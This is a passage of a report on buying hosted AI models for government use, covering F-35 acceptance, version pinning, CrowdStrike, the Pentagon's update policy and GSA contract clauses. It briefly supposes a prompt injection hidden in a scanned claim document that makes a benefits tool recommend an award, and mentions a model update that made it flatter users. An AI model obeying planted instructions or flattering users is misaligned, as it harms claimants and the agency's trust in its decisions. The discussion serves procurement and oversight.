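Tests of the F-35 fighter did reveal the problem, and the US military later accepted the aircraft anyway. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion set of new hardware and software that gives the aircraft more processing power and memory for later upgrades. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, began building aircraft with the TR-3 hardware before the software worked. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably, and other tests showed problems with the radar and cockpit displays.

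The US military stopped accepting these F-35s in July 2023, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025). Lockheed Martin kept building them and parked them at its own facilities. A year later, the programme office, which buys the F-35 for the US services and their partners, began accepting aircraft that could not fight. Officials told GAO that continuing to refuse delivery was too risky, since more than 100 aircraft might have accumulated at the company's sites. Forecast International values those aircraft at about $9 billion.

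The acceptance was provisional. The services could use the aircraft for training, and the programme office withheld about $5 million for each one. It would release part of this money when Lockheed Martin met certain conditions, such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 the office had accepted 174 aircraft on these terms. If it withheld the full amount for each, the total would be about $870 million. Forecast International's figures imply a price of roughly $90 million an aircraft, so the company would have received about 94% of the price before the aircraft could be used in combat.

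Other payments weakened the pressure further. Part of the contract's incentive fee was for delivering on time, and officials projected that the company would lose most of that part because of TR-3. GAO found that the programme office then changed the contract to redirect more than $100 million of the unearned fees to better software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, TR-3 hardware and test equipment. These were plausible ways to address the causes of the delay, but a supplier has less reason to fear losing a bonus if it expects the buyer to find another use for the money.

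The contract also let Lockheed Martin earn fees for readiness far below the required level. GAO compared the required "full mission capable" rate, the share of time that an aircraft can perform all its missions, with the rate at which the fee started. For the Air Force's F-35A in 2020, these were 72% and 40%. For the Navy's F-35C in 2021, they were 75% and 7%. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that from 2020 to 2023 the programme office paid more than $114 million in incentive fees for readiness and the supply of parts, while both generally stagnated or got worse. In 19 of 39 periods, the office and the company adjusted the recorded rate upwards to allow for causes outside the company's control.

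TR-3 was still incomplete long after deliveries resumed. In 2025, GAO expected combat-capable aircraft with the upgrade in 2026, about three years late. The Pentagon's test office found that work on the software had "stagnated" during 2025, according to *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' Despite Iran Missions, Pentagon Report Finds*, a Ground News summary of press coverage. Unstable software left the promised capabilities largely unusable that year.

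Readiness fell over the same period, but TR-3 explains only part of the fall. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) puts the whole fleet's full mission capable rate at 38% in fiscal 2021 and 25% in fiscal 2025. For the F-35A, Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues* gives 54% in 2021, 36.2% in 2024 and 28.5% in 2025. Air Force officials blamed part of the drop from 2024 to 2025 on new aircraft that could not yet perform every mission. Most of the decline came earlier, when few or none of those aircraft were in service, and shortages of spare parts had been hurting the fleet for years.

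Existing tests were enough to catch the TR-3 problem, but the programme had no agreement, made before production began, about what would happen if the hardware was ready and the software was not. Such an agreement could have slowed production until the software passed. It could also have set the terms of provisional acceptance, including the permitted uses, the sum withheld, the tests for releasing that sum and a date after which the price would fall. The programme office had to settle much of this when it already had a field full of aircraft and a training fleet to supply.

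An agency can face the same pressure when its model is retired. Suppose the successor writes good award letters but often gets the appeal deadline wrong in refusal letters. If the old model stops working on 11 December, the agency may have to choose between using a faulty tool and letting a backlog of claims grow. A contract could let the agency accept the successor for award letters only, pay part of the fee, and pay the rest when the refusal letters pass the same tests as before. The agency could negotiate those terms much more easily in June than in December, when the old model is about to stop working.

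### How far the comparison holds

These programmes had much more detailed specifications than a buyer of a hosted model usually has. Even the F-35's many defects are evidence of how much its contract specified. Lockheed Martin has delivered every batch of aircraft with requests for "major variances", which are departures from the contract's specifications. GAO counted 830 different variances, of which 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. The records were poor, and the programme's database did not include the risk or cost of each variance. But the specifications were detailed enough for anyone to tell that a part meant to last 8,000 flight hours had cracked early.

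No specification lists every property of a good benefits letter. The nearest substitute is an acceptance suite, the buyer's own set of test cases and scoring rules, kept from the supplier. A suite can check that the amount and the appeal deadline are right. It can check less well whether a refusal is clear and humane, and it does not cover faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the flattery that OpenAI's release tests missed in April 2025.

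The three programmes also had much better configuration control, a record of exactly which version was in use and who had changed it. Boeing kept dated revisions of its MCAS requirements, so investigators could compare the timing of the redesign and the request about the manual almost to the minute. GAO staff read the Patriot's programs and repeated the calculations behind the correction. The MCAS case shows that keeping good records does not ensure that people pass them on, but the records did let investigators find out what had happened. A customer who suspects that a hosted model has changed normally has only its outputs and the supplier's word to go on.

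Owning the hardware gave the buyers control over when it changed. A crew had to shut down its Patriot for at least one to two hours to install each update, so no battery changed without its crew's knowledge. A hosted model can change between two requests without the agency's knowledge. An agency that runs a model's weights on its own machines regains much of the control the Army had, but it must also install every correction itself, as the Army did.

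Repairs reach users faster when a model is hosted. After the Israeli data arrived, the Army took five days to release corrected Patriot software and ten more to get it to Dhahran, because it had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for all its users in about 24 hours. A faulty update can spread just as fast. In July 2024, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

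Quick delivery helps only after someone has found the fault, and the time spent finding it can cancel the advantage. Anthropic took 30 days to correct the routing fault of August 2025, twice as long as the Army took from the first Israeli data to the delivery of its correction. The Patriot's error was easy to study because it grew in proportion to running time, so one measurement at eight hours was enough to predict failure at 20. Nobody can extrapolate from a language model's answers in that way. If the benefits tool handles 10-page files well and 40-page files slightly worse, the agency still can't predict how it will handle 100-page files and would have to test them.

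The stakes also differ. A claimant who is wrongly refused can appeal, although the months without income may do serious harm. An agency can therefore reasonably accept less evidence than an aviation regulator and rely more on finding and correcting errors. That argument is much weaker for a defence buyer that uses a hosted model to help identify targets, because an error may be as irreversible as the one at Dhahran and the buyer has less control over the system than the Patriot's crew had.

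The cases are also drawn from serious failures. Investigators wrote about the Patriot update that left a clock error in place, and gave little attention to wartime changes that may have made the system better at tracking Scuds. A rule that froze every system at the version that was tested would have blocked both those changes and the clock correction. Fast rollback makes updates less risky, but only while the supplier still runs the earlier version.

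## Choosing whether to fix the version or take updates

Version pinning means fixing a system to one snapshot, so that an update takes effect only when the buyer decides. The Army had this control over its Patriot batteries automatically, because a crew had to shut a battery down to install an update. A buyer of a hosted model pins the version through the model name that its software sends with each request, which fixes only the layers that the supplier ties to that name.

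### Names that move

The benefits tool's own software works the same way whether it requests a snapshot or an alias, so the agency's developers may not notice when the supplier points an alias at a newer version.

The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's "gpt-5.6" looks similar, but OpenAI's *Changelog* lists it as an alias that sends requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer who knows one company's naming rule could easily misread the other's names.

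Suppliers also differ in how much warning they give. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name, but the notice is less useful if customers can't test the new model before the switch. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 and moved "gemini-flash-latest" to it in the same announcement, according to a copy of its changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026). Customers without an earlier preview could have known the date of the switch but could not have tested the model beforehand. Anthropic usually moved its aliases within a week of a release and recommended specific versions for production use, according to its *Models overview* as it stood in September 2025.

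A "latest" model name in Google's Gemini API can point to a preview or experimental model. The auto-updated aliases on Google Cloud, Google's service for larger organisations, always point to a stable model.

Some models have no dated snapshot. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model because the company offered it only as "gpt-5-chat-latest". An agency should find out whether a snapshot exists before it awards a contract. Without one, the supplier can replace the model the day after it passes the agency's acceptance tests.

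### What a snapshot holds constant

Anthropic makes the most specific promise. It says it will not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and will release any new version under a new name. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". If a customer notices a change when the model name has not changed, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. The faults of August 2025 were in these excluded parts of the service, and some of their effects were more than minor.

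Google's wording is weaker. It says its stable models "usually don't change", which would give a buyer little to enforce. OpenAI's developer pages have described snapshots as a way to lock a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". A customer quoted that phrase in the forum thread *Model comparison pages* and called it untrue, alleging that OpenAI had been making "stealth changes" to versioned models for nearly two years. This is an anecdote, but the customer was right to object to the word "behavior", because a supplier can change how the service behaves without changing the weights. OpenAI's API reference of July 2025 was more careful, describing outputs as variable by nature and advising customers to combine pinned versions with their own tests.

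Buying the same snapshot through a cloud company can add a choice about where requests are processed. In October 2025, Anthropic stated that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform, and AWS's *Available models* confirms that one of Amazon's services uses Anthropic's own model names. But from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI offered both regional endpoints, which keep requests within a geographic area, and global ones, which send them wherever there is capacity. If the agency tested the tool on a regional endpoint and later switched to a global one to avoid outages, it would have the same weights but would be using them under conditions it had not tested.

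For an agency that calls the model directly, pinning the version mainly fixes the weights. The supplier can still change the serving software, filters and routing. An agency that buys an integrator's product may not know whether the integrator uses an alias.

### Why a pinned model still gives different answers

A pinned model can answer the same question differently from one minute to the next, even if nobody changes any layer. The main cause is the number of requests a server is handling, as Horace He of Thinking Machines showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Engineers often instead blame chips that do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

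A server processes requests in batches, and its software divides up the additions according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a customer can't control what other customers send.

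He asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature set to zero so that it always chose the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and many differences between benefit letters would be just as harmless. The experiment counted distinct answers, so it can't show how often the differences matter.

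Thinking Machines also published software that remedies this by doing the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but it was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new software and 42 with an improved one. An agency that runs its own model could accept that delay. A customer of a hosted model can't install the software, and the supplier would need more chips to serve the same number of customers.

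The agency therefore can't reconstruct a decision by running an old letter again. If a claimant appeals in March against a refusal sent in January, a new run shows only what the tool might have written. To explain the refusal, the agency needs the original draft, the documents the tool retrieved and the name of the model it used, so it has to save them at the time. Pinning the version makes a rerun more informative, but the agency still needs to keep these records.

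### CrowdStrike and the scope of a pin

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows what can happen when customers control only some of the updates. The company's security product, Falcon, uses a program called a sensor on each customer's computers. Customers could install the latest sensor or stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out files describing new attack patterns, which it called Rapid Response Content. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these files came directly from its cloud, and customers' version settings did not apply to them.

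At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a faulty content file. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but computers that had received it were already crashing. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that more than 8 million Windows computers crashed.

The underlying defect was in the sensor software, which customers did control. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that sensor version 7.11, released in February, defined 21 values that a content file could check but supplied only 20. Earlier content files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look there. The July file required a specific value in that position, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. Customers had run the defective code for months without trouble, and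 a customer who delayed sensor updates would have avoided the crash only by using a version nearly five months old.

Delta Air Lines claims that it chose not to receive automatic updates. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta's claims of computer trespass and gross negligence to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. If Delta did make that choice, it may have believed the setting covered everything CrowdStrike sent.

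A contract that says the supplier "will not change the model" could leave an agency in the same position. The weights would stay fixed, like the sensor, while the supplier kept updating the filters around them. Anthropic's retrained biology filter of August 2026 could have changed the drafts a benefits tool produced, even though the tool was correctly pinned to Fable 5.

Freezing the filters too would often be a mistake, because suppliers use them to block new attacks quickly. CrowdStrike had a similar reason for sending content separately from the sensor. Its later changes are a better model for a contract. It began releasing content in stages, starting with a small group of machines, let customers choose when and where to install it, and offered release notes for content updates. In the judge's account of the lawsuit, Delta argued that testing the July file on a single computer would have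 revealed the error.

### The cost of staying on an old version

Pinning the model keeps the agency's November scores relevant for as long as it uses the tool in the same conditions. It also prevents two claimants with the same illness from being treated differently because the supplier released a new model between their letters. If the drafts get worse, the agency can look first at the layers other than the model.

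But a pinned model keeps its faults as well as its good behaviour. Suppose claimants discover that a sentence hidden in a scanned document can make the tool recommend an award, an attack called prompt injection. The supplier might be able to filter out some of these sentences, but it has promised not to alter the model's weights, so retraining the model to fix the fault would require a new version. The US standards agency NIST considers attacks on AI systems more numerous and powerful than the available defences (quoted in Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*), so a pinned model is likely to become easier to attack as people learn its weaknesses.

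An old version can also harm people by being worse than its successor. If the successor makes half as many mistakes about appeal deadlines, the agency will send letters with avoidable errors for as long as it keeps the old snapshot. Knowing the old version's error rate helps only if that rate is acceptable. Pinning is also temporary because suppliers retire their snapshots, and an agency that waits until the last moment to switch has less time to test the replacement. Suppliers can remove aliases too. OpenAI scheduled the removal of "chatgpt-image-latest" for 1 December 2026.

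Pinning is the better starting point for most uses, but only if the buyer has tested the version it pins. Otherwise the buyer keeps faults it doesn't know about.

### The Pentagon's 30-day aim

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has chosen to take updates. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his AI office to arrange for suppliers' latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models (Department of War, 2026). The memo lists testing, certification and security authorisations among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The memo sets no minimum amount of testing for a new model.

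Hegseth was reacting to real delays. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely need three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks. Even if the Army has already approved a system for its office network, it has to assess it separately for disconnected devices in the field.

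The first months under the new policy were slower than the memo envisaged. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. This was a new supplier's product, though, and updating one the department has already approved should be quicker.

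Courtney proposes matching the checks to the risk. Chatbots and administrative tools would get an automated certification within 72 hours. Mission-support tools, such as those for planning supplies, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process with no fixed deadline. The principle is sensible, but the categories depend too much on the type of software. The benefits tool is administrative, yet a wrong refusal can leave someone without income, and a 72-hour scan would not show whether its refusals are right.

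Thirty days is enough for a useful test of the benefits tool if the agency already has its test cases and scoring rules. If each caseworker can score 25 drafts a day, four caseworkers would need five working days for the 500 closed cases. Security checks could run at the same time. The agency could then use the new version on live claims for two weeks, with a caseworker checking every draft. That leaves about a week to correct the prompt and repeat some tests. If the agency had to write the cases and scoring rules after the release, it would probably miss the deadline.

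Rare faults are harder to find in the time available, and longer testing does not always reveal them. Anthropic missed the harm from its 100-word limit in several weeks of testing but found it with a broader set of tests. A month of varied tests could therefore be more useful than three months of narrow ones. For a system that helps select targets, neither is likely to be enough, because rare errors matter most and testers need to see the system in many different operations.

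The pace of releases is another difficulty. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on the same day, so with Gemini the portal offers models from at least three suppliers. If each supplier released a model every two months, a new one would arrive about every 20 days, before the previous model's 30 days were over.

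The department could reduce the pressure by offering a new model for general use within 30 days while keeping a tested application on its existing snapshot. Officials might resist this, because Hegseth also wrote that the department can't rely on models that are "months or years old".

### Four choices and three uses

A buyer can combine control and currency in four main ways.

| Choice | What stays fixed | Who decides when to update | Main weakness |
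|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Only the name | Supplier | Test results may describe a version no longer in use |
| Snapshot | Mainly the weights | Buyer, until retirement | Faults in the weights remain |
| Snapshot with scheduled upgrades | Mainly the weights, between upgrades | Buyer, on planned dates | Regular testing costs staff time |
| Self-hosted open weights | Weights, serving software and filters | Buyer | Buyer must find and install every repair |

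Scheduled upgrades suit the benefits tool best. The agency might move to a new snapshot every autumn, well away from April, when it loads the new benefit rates. If it changed the model and the rates together and the amounts came out wrong, it would not know which change caused the error. The schedule should allow an earlier upgrade to fix a serious security flaw. Self-hosting would let the agency install the batch-independent software and reproduce old drafts much more closely, but with only two people who understand its AI system, it would struggle to run the service safely.

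A cyber-defence team has more reason to take updates quickly. Suppose its tool reads security alerts and cuts suspicious computers off from the network. Attackers change their methods constantly, and a year-old snapshot may miss attacks that a newer model would catch. The team may have no choice if its supplier offers a model only under an alias, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5 chat model. An alias moves every request to the new version at once, a risk familiar to CrowdStrike's customers. If the new version wrongly treated a routine software update as an attack, the tool could disconnect most of an organisation's computers in minutes.

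If the supplier offers snapshots, the team could upgrade every few weeks and send a small share of alerts to each new version first. If the supplier offers only an alias, the team can reduce the damage by restricting what the tool can do on its own, for example by requiring an analyst's approval once the tool has disconnected ten computers in an hour. That limit would work whatever the supplier changed, including the filters.

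The third use is a vision model in a mine-hunting underwater drone with no network link. The drone can't call a hosted model, so the navy has to put the weights on board, which makes the system unusually stable. If the drone always processes one image at a time on the same chip and software, it avoids the varying batch sizes that led Qwen to give 80 different answers. A replacement chip could still change the arithmetic, so the navy would need to record the hardware as well as the model version.

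The danger here is that the model stays the same while the sea and the mines change. A drone tested in clear water may later work in a muddy estuary, or meet a type of mine that was not in its training images. No supplier can correct it remotely, and the 30-day aim is of little use to a drone that stays at sea longer than that. The navy could plan upgrades for port visits, but drones return at different times, so the fleet would run two versions for some weeks. A crew deciding whether a channel is safe would need to know which version had searched it.

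## Writing the clauses on notice, evaluation and remedies

Pinning a version does not control the filters, routing and serving software around a model, and it works only until the supplier retires the snapshot. The buyer depends on its contract for everything else. The most developed public example of such contract terms is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's central purchasing. GSA published two drafts of the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in 2026 before adopting a final version. Most of the text protects government data, but two paragraphs cover changes to a model, the buyer's own tests and the remedies if the model gets worse.

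### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to give 30 days' notice before changing the AI systems they had disclosed to the government or bringing in a new service provider. They had to report any change that weakened safety limits or made the outputs more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse within seven days of identifying it. Before replacing or withdrawing a model, they had to use "reasonable effort" to let the government try the successor while the old model was still running. The trial would last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

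The draft also let the government test the system at any time with its own benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and suspend it until the contractor dealt with any performance problems. If the government ended the contract because the system violated GSA's "Unbiased AI Principles", which called for truthful and politically neutral answers, the contractor owed the cost of decommissioning the system, or taking it out of use, and the draft set no limit on that cost.

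The revision that GSA published for comment on 17 June would greatly expand the notice requirements, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). The 30-day duty would now cover any planned material change affecting the service, and an emergency change would require immediate notice. Each notice would have to describe the change, how the contractor had evaluated it, its drawbacks and any rollback available. The revision would also protect contractors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would have to send a written complaint explaining its basis, and could claim decommissioning costs only if the contractor then failed to fix the problem.

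Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the final clause took effect on 19 October and includes changes that industry groups had requested. GSA issued it in memo RGO-2026-01 as a class deviation, which departs from the agency's published regulations and applies before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts. The formal rulemaking will include another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

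| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Same | Same |
| Access to the successor | Reasonable effort; 30 days (major) or 15 (minor) | Same | Same, with a weaker duty if another company controls the retirement |
| Buyer's own benchmarks | Allowed; contractor must provide the tools | Allowed | Allowed; contractor makes best efforts to provide the tools |
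| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped at a share of contract value, left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The table leaves out the 30 days' notice of planned changes. Neither Will nor Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, mentions that duty when describing the final clause. An agency that wants this notice should check whether the clause in its own contract requires it, and add the requirement if it is missing.

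Over the three versions, GSA mostly softened the duties that depend on others' cooperation, such as access to a successor model. It kept the rights the government can use alone and widened the right to suspend. An agency should plan with that difference in mind, because it can test a tool or switch it off without anyone's help.

GSA also narrowed the clause's scope from every kind of AI system in the March draft to only large language models in the June draft. The final clause would therefore not cover the vision model in the mine-hunting drone. It does cover the benefits tool, because that tool is built on a language model and processes government data.

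### What the deadlines leave open

The seven-day clock starts when the contractor identifies a harmful change, which may be long after the harm began. A routing fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August 2025, and Anthropic made the main repair, correcting the routing, on 4 September. If this clause had applied and Anthropic had counted the fault as identified that day, notice would have been due on 11 September, 37 days after the fault began and a week after the main repair. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update about two days after noticing the model's flattery, so a notice sent on the seventh day would have come about five days after the reversal.

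Late notices still have some value. An agency that learned on 11 September that its tool had been faulty since 5 August could find and check the letters it sent in between. It would need the dates the fault began and ended, and the share of its own requests affected. GSA's list of what a notice must contain includes the change, its purpose, the evaluation approach and the negative effects found. An agency should also ask for the dates.

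That list suits a deliberate update better than an accident, which has no purpose to describe. A supplier could argue that a compiler fault is not a "change" and so requires no notice. Will quotes the final wording as a duty to report any "material change that materially increases" bias, so the supplier could also dispute whether the change was material and whether it materially increased bias.

The duty also gives a contractor a reason not to test. A contractor that runs 500 test cases every night will identify problems and have to report them, while one that runs none can truthfully say it identified nothing. The most careful contractor will then report the most problems and may look like the worst one. To prevent this, the contract should specify who tests the system and how often.

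Under a "reasonable efforts" clause, an integrator might ask the model company to keep an old model running for another month and be refused. The integrator has probably done what the clause requires, but the agency still has no trial period, so Zava warns against reading the clause as a guarantee. He would ask when the trial period starts and which endpoint (the network address that receives requests) the buyer can use to reach the successor. Those are good questions to ask during a pilot, when the buyer can still back out.

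The shorter trial for a minor version is hard to justify. The March draft did not define "major" or "minor", and a supplier's version numbers are a poor guide to risk. Claude Opus 4.7 sounds like a minor version, but it dropped the temperature setting. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did not change the model's name. Fifteen days may be enough for the benefits agency, but only if the cases are ready and the caseworkers are free.

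### Integrators and the companies that supply them

Many contractors that sell AI to the government do not make the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products and services to the federal government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that integrators have no leverage to make a model company give advance notice of changes. Integrators often learn of a change only if the model company publishes release notes. The coalition argued that integrators should not be liable for failing to pass on news they never received.

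That complaint is fair for accidental faults and silent updates, but weaker for retirements, which model companies announce publicly. It also leaves out the precautions an integrator can take, such as choosing a model with a longer notice period or testing its product every day. The coalition wanted to limit the duty to changes that the contractor knew of or could reasonably discover from information the model company disclosed. That wording would give an integrator no reason to run its own tests.

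GSA partly accommodated the objection. Zava explains that when another company controls a model's deprecation, the contractor has five business days from receiving that company's notice to tell the government, and must then make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. This delay would often do little harm. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that the September 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. An integrator that used all five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving 54 of the 61 days. But OpenAI may give only two weeks' notice for a preview model, and the same delay would use up half of that.

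As Zava describes it, the five-day rule covers deprecations. If the model company retrains a filter, the agency still has to rely on the seven-day duty and on the integrator noticing the effect.

A related dispute concerned flow-down, the passing of duties from the main contract to subcontractors and suppliers. The June draft had separate clauses for companies that develop a model, host it, adapt it or deliver the finished product. A contractor could instead collect signed statements of compliance from those companies. The coalition replied that the big model companies won't negotiate their standard terms and don't sign such statements for individual contracts. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download may not know that an integrator is using them.

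GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. Will reports that the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what the chipmaker Nvidia had proposed. GSA chose this test to protect data, but it also works fairly well for model changes. A company can usually alter a running model only if it operates the computers that receive the requests, which means it also handles the data. The test mainly misses software that the host installs but someone else writes, such as the compiler that exposed a fault in Claude's answers. The compiler's makers had no need to see customers' requests.

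The prime contractor, the company that signed with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the contractor must make best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service between the agency and the contractor, but it can't bind a model company that never signed it. The contractor may therefore have to notify the agency of something its own supplier has no duty to report.

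As an alternative, the coalition had suggested that GSA itself negotiate government terms with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accepted. This was one of the best ideas in the comments, because a model company can easily refuse hundreds of integrators that each ask for 30 days' notice, but it might change its terms for the whole federal government.

### What the buyer can test and recover

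The right to run benchmarks does the most to make up for the weak notices, because the agency can test without waiting for the supplier to identify anything. In every version, the right covers the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. Testing that configuration matters because faults can stay hidden when testers use a slightly different product from the one customers use, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Code. Zava advises trying the test route during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate endpoint would not show how the real service behaves.

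Each test sends the agency's cases to the supplier's computers, so the agency has to protect its acceptance suite. The March draft did this by classing the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which the supplier could not use to train or improve a model. Without such a rule, the suite could end up in the training data for the next version, and a high score from that version would then mean very little.

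Paragraph (f) of the final clause may help the agency find the cause of a bad score. It requires a summary of the recorded steps between the request and the answer, including which model the system routed the request to and which documents it retrieved. If 40 drafts get worse overnight and the summaries show that all 40 went to a substitute model, the agency knows whom to ask. Zava points out that the duty covers only what the system already records, and suggests getting one summary during the pilot to see what is missing.

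Suspension is a strong right, but it is hard for a busy office to use because the backlog of claims grows from the first day. The March draft left unclear whether the government would keep paying during a suspension. An agency should settle that before it signs, because a supplier that still receives its monthly fee has little reason to hurry.

The final clause caps the government's claim for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, which can be far less than 25% of the contract. Say the agency has a $2 million contract and bought the benefits tool through one $400,000 order under it. The agency could claim up to $100,000, whereas a cap based on the whole contract would allow up to $500,000. The government can claim this money only after it has ended the contract or order for cause, meaning that the contractor failed to do what it had promised.

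None of that money covers retesting a tool that stays in use, which is the expense an agency will face most often. The March draft did not say who pays for retesting, so in practice whoever employs the testers would pay.

### Rules from other buyers

Under White House budget office memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, agencies should require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features to a system. GSA's clause sets deadlines for that notice. The coalition argued that the June draft was too vague, citing another part of the memorandum, which says agencies should communicate "clear and specific requirements". Defining material change with numbers would help to satisfy both parts of the memorandum.

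FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services, sorts significant changes into tiers. A supplier can make routine recurring changes without notice and report moderate, "adaptive" ones afterwards, but must announce "transformative" ones in advance. Using tiers helps keep important notices from getting lost among trivial ones. But FedRAMP's tiers are based on security risk, and an update can leave every security control intact while making refusal letters worse. An agency should therefore use tiers but write its own tests for what belongs in each.

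The European Union's model clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, follow the AI Act. Under that law, a "substantial modification" is broadly a change that the supplier did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A drop in the quality of letters might affect neither. The model clauses also leave payment, acceptance and liability to the rest of the contract, so a buyer who copies them must still decide who pays for a retest.

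Australia's version 2.0 clauses cover sellers that use AI while providing some other service, a case GSA chose to leave out. If the agency hired a company to answer claims, and the company used a language model only on its own internal systems, GSA's clause would not apply, even though the claimant would get much the same letter either way. A buyer of outsourced services should at least ask whether the seller uses AI and require notice when that changes.

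### Defining a material change

The June draft added a definition of "Material Change", according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. The examples the coalition quotes from that draft include replacing a model, changing its developer and reducing data protection. None sets a numerical threshold, and several use "material" or "materially" again, so the parties could still disagree about which changes are material.

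The benefits agency could avoid much of this with a definition that combines what the supplier did and what the agency measured:

> A material change is any of the following, whatever its cause:
>
> - A different model or model version answers the agency's requests.
> - The supplier changes the system prompt, routing rules, reasoning settings or safety filters that apply to those requests.
> - The tool gets the decision, amount and appeal deadline right in fewer than 465 of the agency's 500 test cases, or gets more than three appeal deadlines wrong.
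> - The average cost of a finished draft rises by more than 10%.
> - The tool starts to do something that used to need a caseworker's approval.

The agency should base the trigger scores on its own tests. It first needs to know how much the tool's score varies when nothing has changed, which it could measure by running the accepted tool five times on the same cases. If the tool gets between 472 and 478 right each time, a score of 465 is unlikely to be ordinary variation. A trigger of 474 would go off often even if the tool hadn't changed, and both sides would soon ignore it.

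Appeal deadlines get a stricter limit because a claimant who misses one may lose the right to challenge a wrong decision. An overall score could hide that harm, because an update that corrected ten amounts but introduced errors in eight deadlines would look like an improvement.

Software can check all three items by comparing the draft with the known answer, so the agency could run this test every week without taking caseworkers away from claims. The test does not measure whether a letter is clear or kind. Caseworkers would still score a full set of drafts after a material change, but the agency could use the weekly results to decide when that was worth doing.

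The supplier will object that it can't check a score from a test it isn't allowed to see. The agency could show the supplier the failed cases and then replace them with new ones of the same kind. GSA took a step toward this in June, when it agreed to explain the basis of a complaint so that the contractor could fix the problem. Replacing the cases takes some effort, but a supplier is unlikely to accept a financial penalty based on a score it can't check.

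### Notice, refusal and rollback

The notice clause should separate changes that can wait from those that can't:

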